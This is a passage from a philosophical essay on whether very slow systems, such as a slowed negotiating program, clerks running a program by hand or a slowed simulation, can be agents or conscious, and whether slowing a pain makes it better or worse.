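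The pay amendment succeeded although everyone who had proposed it was long dead, because an office can outlive the person who holds it. A slow negotiator should therefore write to institutions rather than individuals. But organisations aren't slow at everything. A parliament that takes decades over a treaty can still evacuate its building in minutes, because its members act at human speed.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit ask when a group is an agent. They say an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act on both when the world doesn't match the goal. Their simple example of an agent is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. A group can fail these conditions if its judgements are inconsistent, but none of the conditions includes a time limit.

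Suppose that three trustees agree to repair a dam only if it is unsafe and they have enough money:

| | Is the dam unsafe? | Is there enough money? | Should we repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each trustee is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for the repair while a majority rejects the repair itself. To act as a single agent, the trustees need a procedure that prevents this, such as voting on each reason and repairing the dam if both pass. They would then repair the dam although two of them oppose it, so the group's decision isn't just a count of its members' opinions on the repair.

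Slow deliberation makes this problem worse. If the trust votes on safety in 2005, on money in 2015 and on the repair in 2025, different people may vote each time, and the money may be gone by 2025. An organisation that deliberates for years may become a series of separate committees with the same name, but it can remain one agent if it keeps records, treats earlier decisions as binding until it revises them and checks whether its reasons still hold.

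In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk doubts that a concept of agency based on intentions can show that groups are autonomous agents. Tomczyk prefers an approach like that of Barandiaran and colleagues, whose conditions don't require an agent to be alive. A company might meet these conditions by earning the money that pays its staff. List and Pettit's conditions are closer to Davidson's, but List and Pettit can ascribe beliefs and goals to groups because they define these states by what they do.

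### Clerks who follow a program

Suppose a crowd of clerks runs the negotiator's program by hand. Members of an ordinary organisation contribute their judgements, and the group may change its mind when they change theirs, but the clerks contribute only arithmetic. A clerk who thinks the town should take a worse deal cannot influence the letter without cheating. She intends only to multiply two numbers, and she may not know that she is helping to reject an offer.

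List and Pettit allow for group agents whose members don't know the group's purpose. The clerks and their notes could meet the conditions if the notes represent the offers and the rules reliably produce letters that serve the town's goal. But calling the clerks a group agent on that basis would be misleading, because they might also form a different one. Suppose they elect a committee and go on strike for better pay, while the negotiator wants water and its letters never mention the strike. The clerks would then form a second agent, with different goals from the negotiator they implement.

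Whether the system is an agent depends on the program and on what people do with its results. If the clerks only sort a list of names and have no committee, there is no agent beyond the individual clerks. If they adopt the program's replies as their own policy and act on them together, they form a group agent that uses the program to make decisions. Block's objection to the nation acting as a brain doesn't settle any of these cases, because it concerns experience, which List and Pettit's conditions don't mention.

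### The system alone or the system in its surroundings

The slowed negotiator would become effective if it were moved to a world where officials live for millions of years, even though nothing inside it would change. This shows that it was an agent all along only if agency depends entirely on what is inside a system. Agency might instead depend partly on the system's relation to its surroundings, as being a widow depends on a relation to someone else. Xanthippe became a widow when her husband Socrates died, although she herself did not change.

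Barandiaran and colleagues define a system as an agent "for a particular coupling" with an environment, where a coupling is a way in which the two affect each other. The same system could then be an agent when it exchanges letters but not when it moves through traffic. Accounts based on beliefs, intentions and plans give the surroundings a smaller role. On these accounts, the surroundings affect what the system can learn and what its actions achieve, but it remains an agent even if its actions fail, as long as its beliefs, intentions and plans still cause them in the right way.

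These positions are closer than they seem, because a capacity to act is always a capacity to do something in particular. The slowed negotiator still has the ability to weigh offers, just as sugar in a dry jar is still soluble, and it lacks only partners who will wait. The woman who fell over has lost more, because she no longer has enough control to walk in our world. Asking what a slow system can still do, and where, is therefore more informative than asking only whether it is an agent.

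For a system that must maintain itself, the effect of moving to a slower world depends on what happened before the move. If the negotiator had always managed to pay its bills, it never stopped being an agent. If its own efforts had failed and engineers had kept it running, as doctors keep an unconscious patient alive, the move would restore its agency. If it had already broken down, the move would come too late to restore its agency.

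A slow system may also be able to manage slower processes in its current environment. The negotiator could be too slow to buy this year's water but still capable of managing the river's banks over thousands of years.

### Pauses

Barandiaran and colleagues describe a frozen snapshot of an autonomous system as "a picture of a dead organization", because such a system consists of processes that keep one another going. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, also bases agency on systems that keep themselves far from equilibrium, the state they would otherwise run down to. A switched-off computer does not do this, so on this view a paused system is not an agent until someone restarts it.

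The accounts based on beliefs and plans make it easier to say that agency survives a pause. A sleeping woman still intends to sell her house, and a paused negotiator still has the stored states that will produce its next letter. The comparison isn't exact, because a loud noise can wake the woman, but the negotiator can't respond to anything until someone restarts it. Still, the negotiator's intentions are better preserved in one respect. Suber notes that people waking from unconsciousness pass through a distinctive waking-up state, but a machine could resume exactly where it left off.

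It is more natural to ascribe agency to a whole process, including the pauses between its steps, than only to the moments when it is computing. Two machines might each run a million times slower than usual, one because it rests between steps and the other because each step takes longer. They could write the same letters on the same days, yet if agency stopped during every rest, however short, the first would be an agent for only a millionth of the time and the second would be an agent throughout. If agency belongs to the whole process, a pause between steps doesn't interrupt it, but a machine that nobody will ever restart is no longer an agent.

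### Agents too slow for us to notice

People may deny that slow systems are agents just because they don't move at a human pace. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner tested this in four studies in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*. In one, people marked on a 115-millimetre line how much of a mind various things seemed to have. Humans averaged 108, Venus flytraps 32, vines 18, sunflowers 11 and rocks 6. Animals whose speed seemed closest to a human's got higher ratings, but brain weight did not predict the ratings.

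Another study used films of robots, toys and moving shapes, some between two and 14 times slower than normal. Viewers ascribed the most mind to the figures at normal speed. In the last study, a purple blob slid down a street at the same speed in every film, while the people behind it moved at its speed, a third of its speed or about three times its speed. Viewers ascribed more mind to the blob when the people moved at its speed, although the effect was small. Relative speed therefore influences judgements about minds even when the thing being judged stays the same.

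Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) offer a different explanation in *Timescale Halo*. They found that observers view people who walk at an average speed more favourably in general, so the ratings may reflect liking rather than perceived mind. Either explanation is a reason to distrust our first impressions of slow systems. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that people gain little from working out what a very slow creature wants, because they can easily outmanoeuvre it. That would explain why we ignore slow agents, but it isn't evidence that none exist. Suber similarly warned that researchers could define intelligence too narrowly to recognise it when they came across it.

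But speeding up a film can also make purposeless things look purposeful. In a 1944 experiment, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles and a circle, and most viewers described the shapes as characters with desires. A better test at any speed is to change something relevant to the supposed goal and see whether the behaviour adjusts. If someone moves the lamp, a seedling bends towards its new position, but rust doesn't change direction to get round an obstacle and reach more iron. The council could test the negotiator by improving an offer and seeing whether the next letter accepted it, though each trial would take 28 and a half years.

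## Whether slowing would change experience and how long it lasts

The council could learn from the letters whether the negotiator has a goal, but not whether it feels anything in the 28 and a half years between them. Shiller, whom Campero and colleagues quote, raised a similar question about a conscious computation that is paused "midway through an experience" for 1,000 years. Does the experience stretch over all that time, or does the subject feel nothing until the machine restarts? Shiller also imagines a machine that sits motionless for centuries between steps, and asks whether its experiences would come and go.

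If pain is a state of a system, it should last as long as the system stays in that state. A fault that froze the satellites of Block's nation on the letter for pain for 1,000 years would then prolong the nation's pain by 1,000 years. A functionalist can avoid this result by appealing to pain's causal role. A paused machine doesn't wince or look for relief, so what it stores during the pause isn't pain. On this view, the pain stops and later resumes, but the subject's experience as a whole is unaffected because the same states occur in the same order as they would have without the pause.

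If this second answer is right, it matters how a machine is slowed. Lowering an ordinary computer chip's clock speed only lengthens the wait between steps, so a chip slowed a millionfold would be idle for all but a millionth of the time. A brain whose electricity and chemistry had slowed by the same factor would never be idle. If nothing is felt during pauses, the brain would be in pain for the whole period and the chip only in very short bursts, although neither could tell whether its pain was continuous.

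Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections to digital consciousness by the level of description they concern and by their force. They place the objection from physical time at the level of algorithms and give it the lowest of three degrees. An objection of that degree implies that consciousness needs something besides computational structure, but not that a digital computer couldn't provide it. This seems right, because a theorist troubled by the pause could add a limit on how long a step may take, and many digital machines would meet it. Anyone who thinks only states and rules matter doesn't need the limit but still has to choose between the two answers, and the usual definition of a computation doesn't determine which one is right.

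### Gaps that a mind can't notice

Signals take time to pass between neurons, and Suber asks why we never notice these delays as jerkiness in our experience. One possible reason is that so many neurons are active at once that the activity of some hides the delays in others. A brain simulated one step at a time might then have more noticeable gaps. Suber came to suspect that this reasoning was mistaken, because a mind made of steps cannot observe the intervals between them from outside.

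He compares the two cases to a film. The audience doesn't notice the gaps between frames because the frames change quickly enough, but at one frame a second everybody would notice. The characters in the story couldn't notice the gaps at any speed. If a mind is related to its computation as the characters are to the film, slowing the computation could never make the mind's experience seem jerky to it.

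The argument doesn't show that experience continues during the gaps. A machine that restarts in exactly the state in which it stopped will compute its answer to "Did you notice anything?" from that state. The answer will be the same after a second or 1,000 years, whether or not the machine felt anything in between, so it isn't evidence either way. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient to below 20°C and stop the circulation for up to about half an hour, during which the brain shows no electrical activity. These patients can recover with their memories intact, but nobody infers from this that they were conscious throughout the operation.

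Human experience might also have gaps. *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2023) reviews evidence that the brain updates conscious perception in separate frames. In one experiment, viewers watched a stream of vertical lines in which one line was displaced to one side and a later line to the other. The two displacements cancelled out if they came less than about 290 to 450 milliseconds apart. When the experimenters showed three displacements, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled out, even though the last two were closer together. This suggests the brain had closed one window of processing and opened another.

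Mogensen points out that sudden changes in what someone experiences don't imply moments without experience. An old cathode-ray screen goes dark between pictures, whereas a liquid-crystal screen holds each picture until the next one replaces it. Consciousness could work either way. Introspection may not tell us which, since an experience of a red circle isn't red or round, and an experience of unbroken time might be full of breaks. If human consciousness flickers, a pause only lengthens a kind of gap that people already have. If it holds each experience until the next, it is harder to rule out that a computation paused for 1,000 years would hold its last experience the whole time.

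### The objection from biological time

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness is probably a property of living things. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* quotes his remark that "a microsecond or a million years" could pass between two steps of a computation and it would still be the same computation. In brains, by contrast, time is "physical, continuous and inescapable". If consciousness depends on this kind of time, a description that leaves it out can't capture everything consciousness needs.

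Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, suggests that such a description might omit, for example, electromagnetic fields, finely timed relations between events, and chemicals such as nitric oxide that spread freely through brain tissue instead of passing from one cell to the next. He also argues that perception developed from the need to stay alive, and that the brain's predictions about its own body continue, at a higher level, the constant repair that keeps each cell going. Unlike a computer, which can stop for a century and restart, an animal would soon die if it stopped regulating itself.

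A functionalist can reply that Seth's contrast is between continuous processes and separate steps, and a fast computer has separate steps too. If the gaps between steps rule out consciousness, they do so whether they last a nanosecond or a year, so slowness is irrelevant. A brain slowed evenly would still be a continuous process, with the relative timing of its parts unchanged. The need to keep going also explains why brains don't pause, but it doesn't show that an experience couldn't survive a pause. A computer's memory doesn't decay when the computer stops, as an unprotected brain does.

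Seth could answer that this misses the connection he is proposing. If feelings are part of how an organism keeps itself alive, something that needs no upkeep may have nothing to feel about. But this objection applies to the fastest computer as much as to a slow crowd of clerks, so it gives no minimum speed. An organism whose upkeep and decay slowed together would struggle to survive just as before. Seth presents his arguments as reasons to find computational functionalism less plausible, not as a disproof.

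### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory measures consciousness by how much a system's parts constrain one another as a whole. According to *Integrated information theory* (2026), the theory's measure, φₛ, is based on how much a system's present state specifies about its states one time-step into the past and the future, beyond what the parts specify separately. The theory uses whichever step length gives the highest φₛ, and *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) lists minutes, seconds, milliseconds and microseconds as possible lengths for the brain.

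The consequence for a slowed system follows from this definition, at least when everything in the system slows equally. Let φ(τ) be the value for the original system with a time-step of length τ. After a slowdown by a factor of k, whatever used to happen in τ happens in kτ, so

φ_slow(kτ) = φ(τ) for every τ.

Slowing a system by a factor of k therefore leaves the highest value unchanged but makes the step at which it occurs k times as long. If the highest value for a brain occurred at a step of a tenth of a second, then for the same brain slowed a millionfold it would occur at a step of a little over a day. Regular rests between steps would be part of the longer step. A single pause of 1,000 years is harder to assess, because no single step length fits both the pause and the computing before and after it.

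The theory also implies that slowing a system would not change the content of its experience. According to *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024), a system's cause–effect structure, the full pattern of what its parts specify about one another's past and future states, accounts for this content "with no additional ingredients". The content includes how long the experience seems to last. Slowing doesn't change the structure, so the experience would last k times longer by the clock but would seem the same length to its subject.

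The wiring, however, matters a great deal. Campero and colleagues describe three networks of three units each, all of which send a signal after counting eight inputs and go through their overall states in the same order. Their connections differ, and by the theory's measure one of the three splits into two systems. An ordinary computer scores low however one describes its program, because everything passes through a central processor. A clerk who did every step alone would presumably score low for the same reason. Even a well-connected crowd would face another obstacle, because a conscious system has to be a maximum of φₛ and each clerk's brain is surely far more integrated than the crowd. An advocate of this theory can therefore deny that the note-passers form a conscious mind for reasons unrelated to their speed.

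### Spaceships, pens and paper

A version of the slow-mind puzzle replaces the clerks with a person writing out a computation by hand. Vasco reposted this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum from a website that collects arguments about digital consciousness. If the right computation is enough for experience, someone could produce one second of a person's experience by doing the calculations over 1,000 years. That second would feel no longer than a second to the person experiencing it. Vasco finds it unbelievable that any set of such simple operations could be conscious, so he rejects computational functionalism.

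A commenter named Toby saw nothing strange in a moment of experience that takes 1,000 years. He pointed out that physics already allows it. A clock on a spaceship travelling at speed v runs slow, as measured from Earth, by the factor

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. At 99.995% of the speed of light γ is 100, so ten seconds of a traveller's thoughts take 1,000 seconds by Earth's clocks. Much closer to the speed of light, one second of thought would take 1,000 years. Nobody supposes that the traveller would lose consciousness.

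Vasco replied that the traveller ages normally by her own clock. He said the comparison would work only if her brain slowed in its own frame of reference. The nearest real case he could think of was a brain preserved by freezing, which he doesn't believe is conscious. Toby answered that Earth's frame of reference is as good as the ship's, and that in Earth's frame every signal and chemical reaction in her brain really is slower.

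Both are right about the physics, but the two kinds of slowing differ in every frame of reference. An object's proper time is the time shown by a clock that travels with it, and all observers agree on it. The traveller's thought takes one second of proper time because time dilation slows everything on the ship equally, including any clock that could reveal the slowdown. The handwritten thought takes 1,000 years of proper time because the pen, the paper and the writer's watch all stay on Earth and only the computation is slow.

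The spaceship example answers one objection to slow minds by showing that an experience can take 1,000 years by somebody's calendar and still be ordinary. It also rules out any minimum speed for consciousness measured by an outside clock, since the traveller would then be conscious according to some observers and unconscious according to others. But a critic can state the minimum in proper time, for example by requiring one signal to follow another within ten milliseconds on a clock carried beside the brain. The traveller meets that condition, but the writer doesn't. The frozen brain isn't good evidence against slow minds either, because it has stopped and will never reach its next state unless someone revives it.

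Defenders of computational functionalism could also exclude the handwritten mind by requiring a computation to be sufficiently concentrated in space and time. The page that Vasco reposted mentions this option, but notes that such a condition is hard to justify and gives up some of the original reasons for tying minds to computation. Vasco's own doubts come from his view that handwritten operations could reproduce a brain's outputs but not its algorithm or its physical workings. He would presumably say the same if the writer were a million times faster.

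### Whether a slower pain is a worse one

If slow systems can feel pain, how we measure the pain's duration matters morally. A 10-second pain run at half speed takes 20 seconds. It might be as bad as it would be at full speed, because the subject goes through the same thing, or twice as bad, because she is in pain for twice as long.

Mogensen describes a thought experiment that leads many people to the first answer. Tiny probes record all activity in a woman's nervous system from birth to death. After she dies, programmers use the recordings to simulate her life several times, at speeds that make it last anywhere from less than an hour to several decades. He assumes for the sake of argument that the simulations are conscious. Since each run feels the same from the inside, as in Salom's closed simulation, each seems to contain the same amount of suffering. The runs differ in clock time but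 not in subjective duration, so it seems that subjective duration is what matters.

One argument for the premise that every run contains equal suffering is that all the runs carry out the same computation. This extends the argument from steps to welfare. If the length of the steps makes no difference to the mind, it shouldn't affect how well or badly a life goes. Mogensen replies that the Turing machine model leaves out time, and that the argument treats this omission as a fact about the mind. Conscious experience takes place in time, so the model is presumably an incomplete account of consciousness, and we can't conclude from the model alone that what it omits is unimportant.

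The argument can also be made without appealing to computation. Imagine two identical brains that go through the same physical events, except that in one of them every signal travels half as fast and every interval is twice as long. They have the same thoughts, make the same complaints and form the same memories. It is hard to believe that the slower one suffers twice as much. Mogensen's objection still applies to anyone who reasons that the brains must suffer equally because they go through the same list of states, since that list also leaves out the rates. But the objection gives no reason to think that the rates matter. Neither side can point to an observation that would decide the question, because both brains would describe their pain in the same words.

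Another argument for equal suffering is that nobody living through the runs could tell them apart. Mogensen answers that we can compare experiences of different lengths only after pairing up their moments. Pairing them by clock time makes the runs very different, while pairing them by how far through the experience the subject seems to be assumes that subjective time is the right measure. Allowing any one-to-one pairing would make some pains of different lengths indistinguishable. Suppose a mind with almost no memory feels an unchanging pain for one second, and a similar mind feels it for two. If we pair each moment t of the shorter pain with moment 2t of the longer, the subject could detect no difference within any pair, yet the longer pain is surely worse.

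This is a good objection to that test of sameness, but it doesn't support measuring pain by the clock. The mind that suffers for two seconds runs at its usual speed, so if it is a computation, it goes through twice as many steps. A mind slowed to half speed would go through only the original number of steps in those two seconds. Someone who thinks pain should be measured in steps can therefore agree that the two-second pain is worse and still deny that the slowed pain is worse.

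### What subjective duration consists of

Mogensen mainly argues that subjective duration no longer seems important once we say what it is. Six minutes of pain are no better for someone who believes they were five, so subjective duration can matter only if the time feels different. He considers two accounts of that difference.

The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips explain why time can seem to slow in an emergency by comparing the speed of a person's thoughts with the speed of events around her. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that five minutes passed before the car stopped, though it took only a few seconds. On this account, everything else seemed slow because her thoughts had sped up. Mogensen argues that a pain is no worse just because more thoughts go by while it lasts. Thinking faster might make the pain more intense by drawing attention to it, or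 less intense by distracting from it, but neither would change how long it lasts.

Another account is that subjective time depends on the number of frames in an experience. Each frame seems to last one unit of time, so an animal with more frames per second would live through more subjective time. A flickering light looks steady to humans above about 60 flashes a second, but the pied flycatcher, a small bird, can see flicker at up to 146. If these limits reflected the number of frames per second, and the badness of pain depended on the number of frames, a second of pain would be about 2.4 times as bad for the bird as for us. Mogensen objects that a mind might have continuous experience with no frames. Its pains would then contain no units to count, or infinitely many, or just one, and none of these gives a sensible measure of how bad they are.

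He tries to defend frame-counting by supposing that consciousness flickers, with each frame lasting x milliseconds and followed by an empty gap of y milliseconds. Packing frames more tightly could then fill the gaps with pain, but the total would rise by a factor of at most 1 + y/x, which is 1.5 for frames of 20 milliseconds and gaps of 10. This couldn't make a pain a million times worse for a mind with a million times as many frames. Even where the total does rise, it rises because more clock time contains pain, so subjective duration matters only as a sign of how much clock time does.

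Mogensen thinks measuring pain by clock time is more plausible than it first appears, but he also takes seriously the idea that neither clock time nor felt time matters in itself. On that view, longer pains might usually be worse because of some other feature that all runs of the same computation share. This would fit the intuition about the two brains without an account of felt time.

If we measure suffering by the clock, a simulated person's year of agony, run a million times faster than normal, would last 32 seconds and count as no worse than half a minute of ordinary agony. That is very hard to accept, because she would have begged for relief on each of 365 simulated days. If we measure by subjective duration, a slowed machine could be in pain for more than 900 years and have suffered only a second's worth. This is odd too, but seems easier to accept, because nobody, including the sufferer,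 would have experienced the wait.

### A ten-second pain at a hundredth of the speed

Suppose a pain that takes ten seconds in an ordinary brain happens in a system a hundred times slower. If the system goes through the whole of the original pain, it takes 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. But if the cause of the pain is in the unslowed world, such as a hot pan that someone takes away after ten seconds, the system will by then have gone through only the first tenth of a second of the original process. The following figures show how many seconds of the original pain each would equal, assuming that the pain is equally intense throughout:

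| What the badness depends on | The whole pain, over 1,000 seconds | The first ten seconds by the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective duration, counted in frames | 10 | 0.1 |
| Clock time, if the system feels pain throughout | 1,000 | 10 |
| Clock time, if the system rests between steps and feels nothing while resting | 10 | 0.1 |
| The computation, whatever its duration | 10 | 0.1 |
| Any of these, if so slow a system feels nothing | 0 | 0 |

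On most of the views, slowing a whole pain leaves it as bad as it was. But if a system that slow feels nothing, there is no pain, and if it feels pain throughout and clock time is what counts, a hundredfold slowdown makes the pain a hundred times worse. At a slowdown factor of a million, a system that felt pain throughout would, by the clock, suffer the equivalent of nearly four months of the original pain. The other figures for the whole pain would stay the same.

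Slowing a simulation that might be in pain is therefore an unreliable way to reduce the harm. It would end the suffering if a system that slow felt nothing. Otherwise, it would spread the same suffering over a longer time and delay any relief, or even multiply the suffering. Pausing the simulation is safe if a paused system feels nothing, but if an experience can stretch over a pause, pausing it during pain could be the worst choice. An operator who is unsure could let the simulation run until the pain has passed and then pause it.
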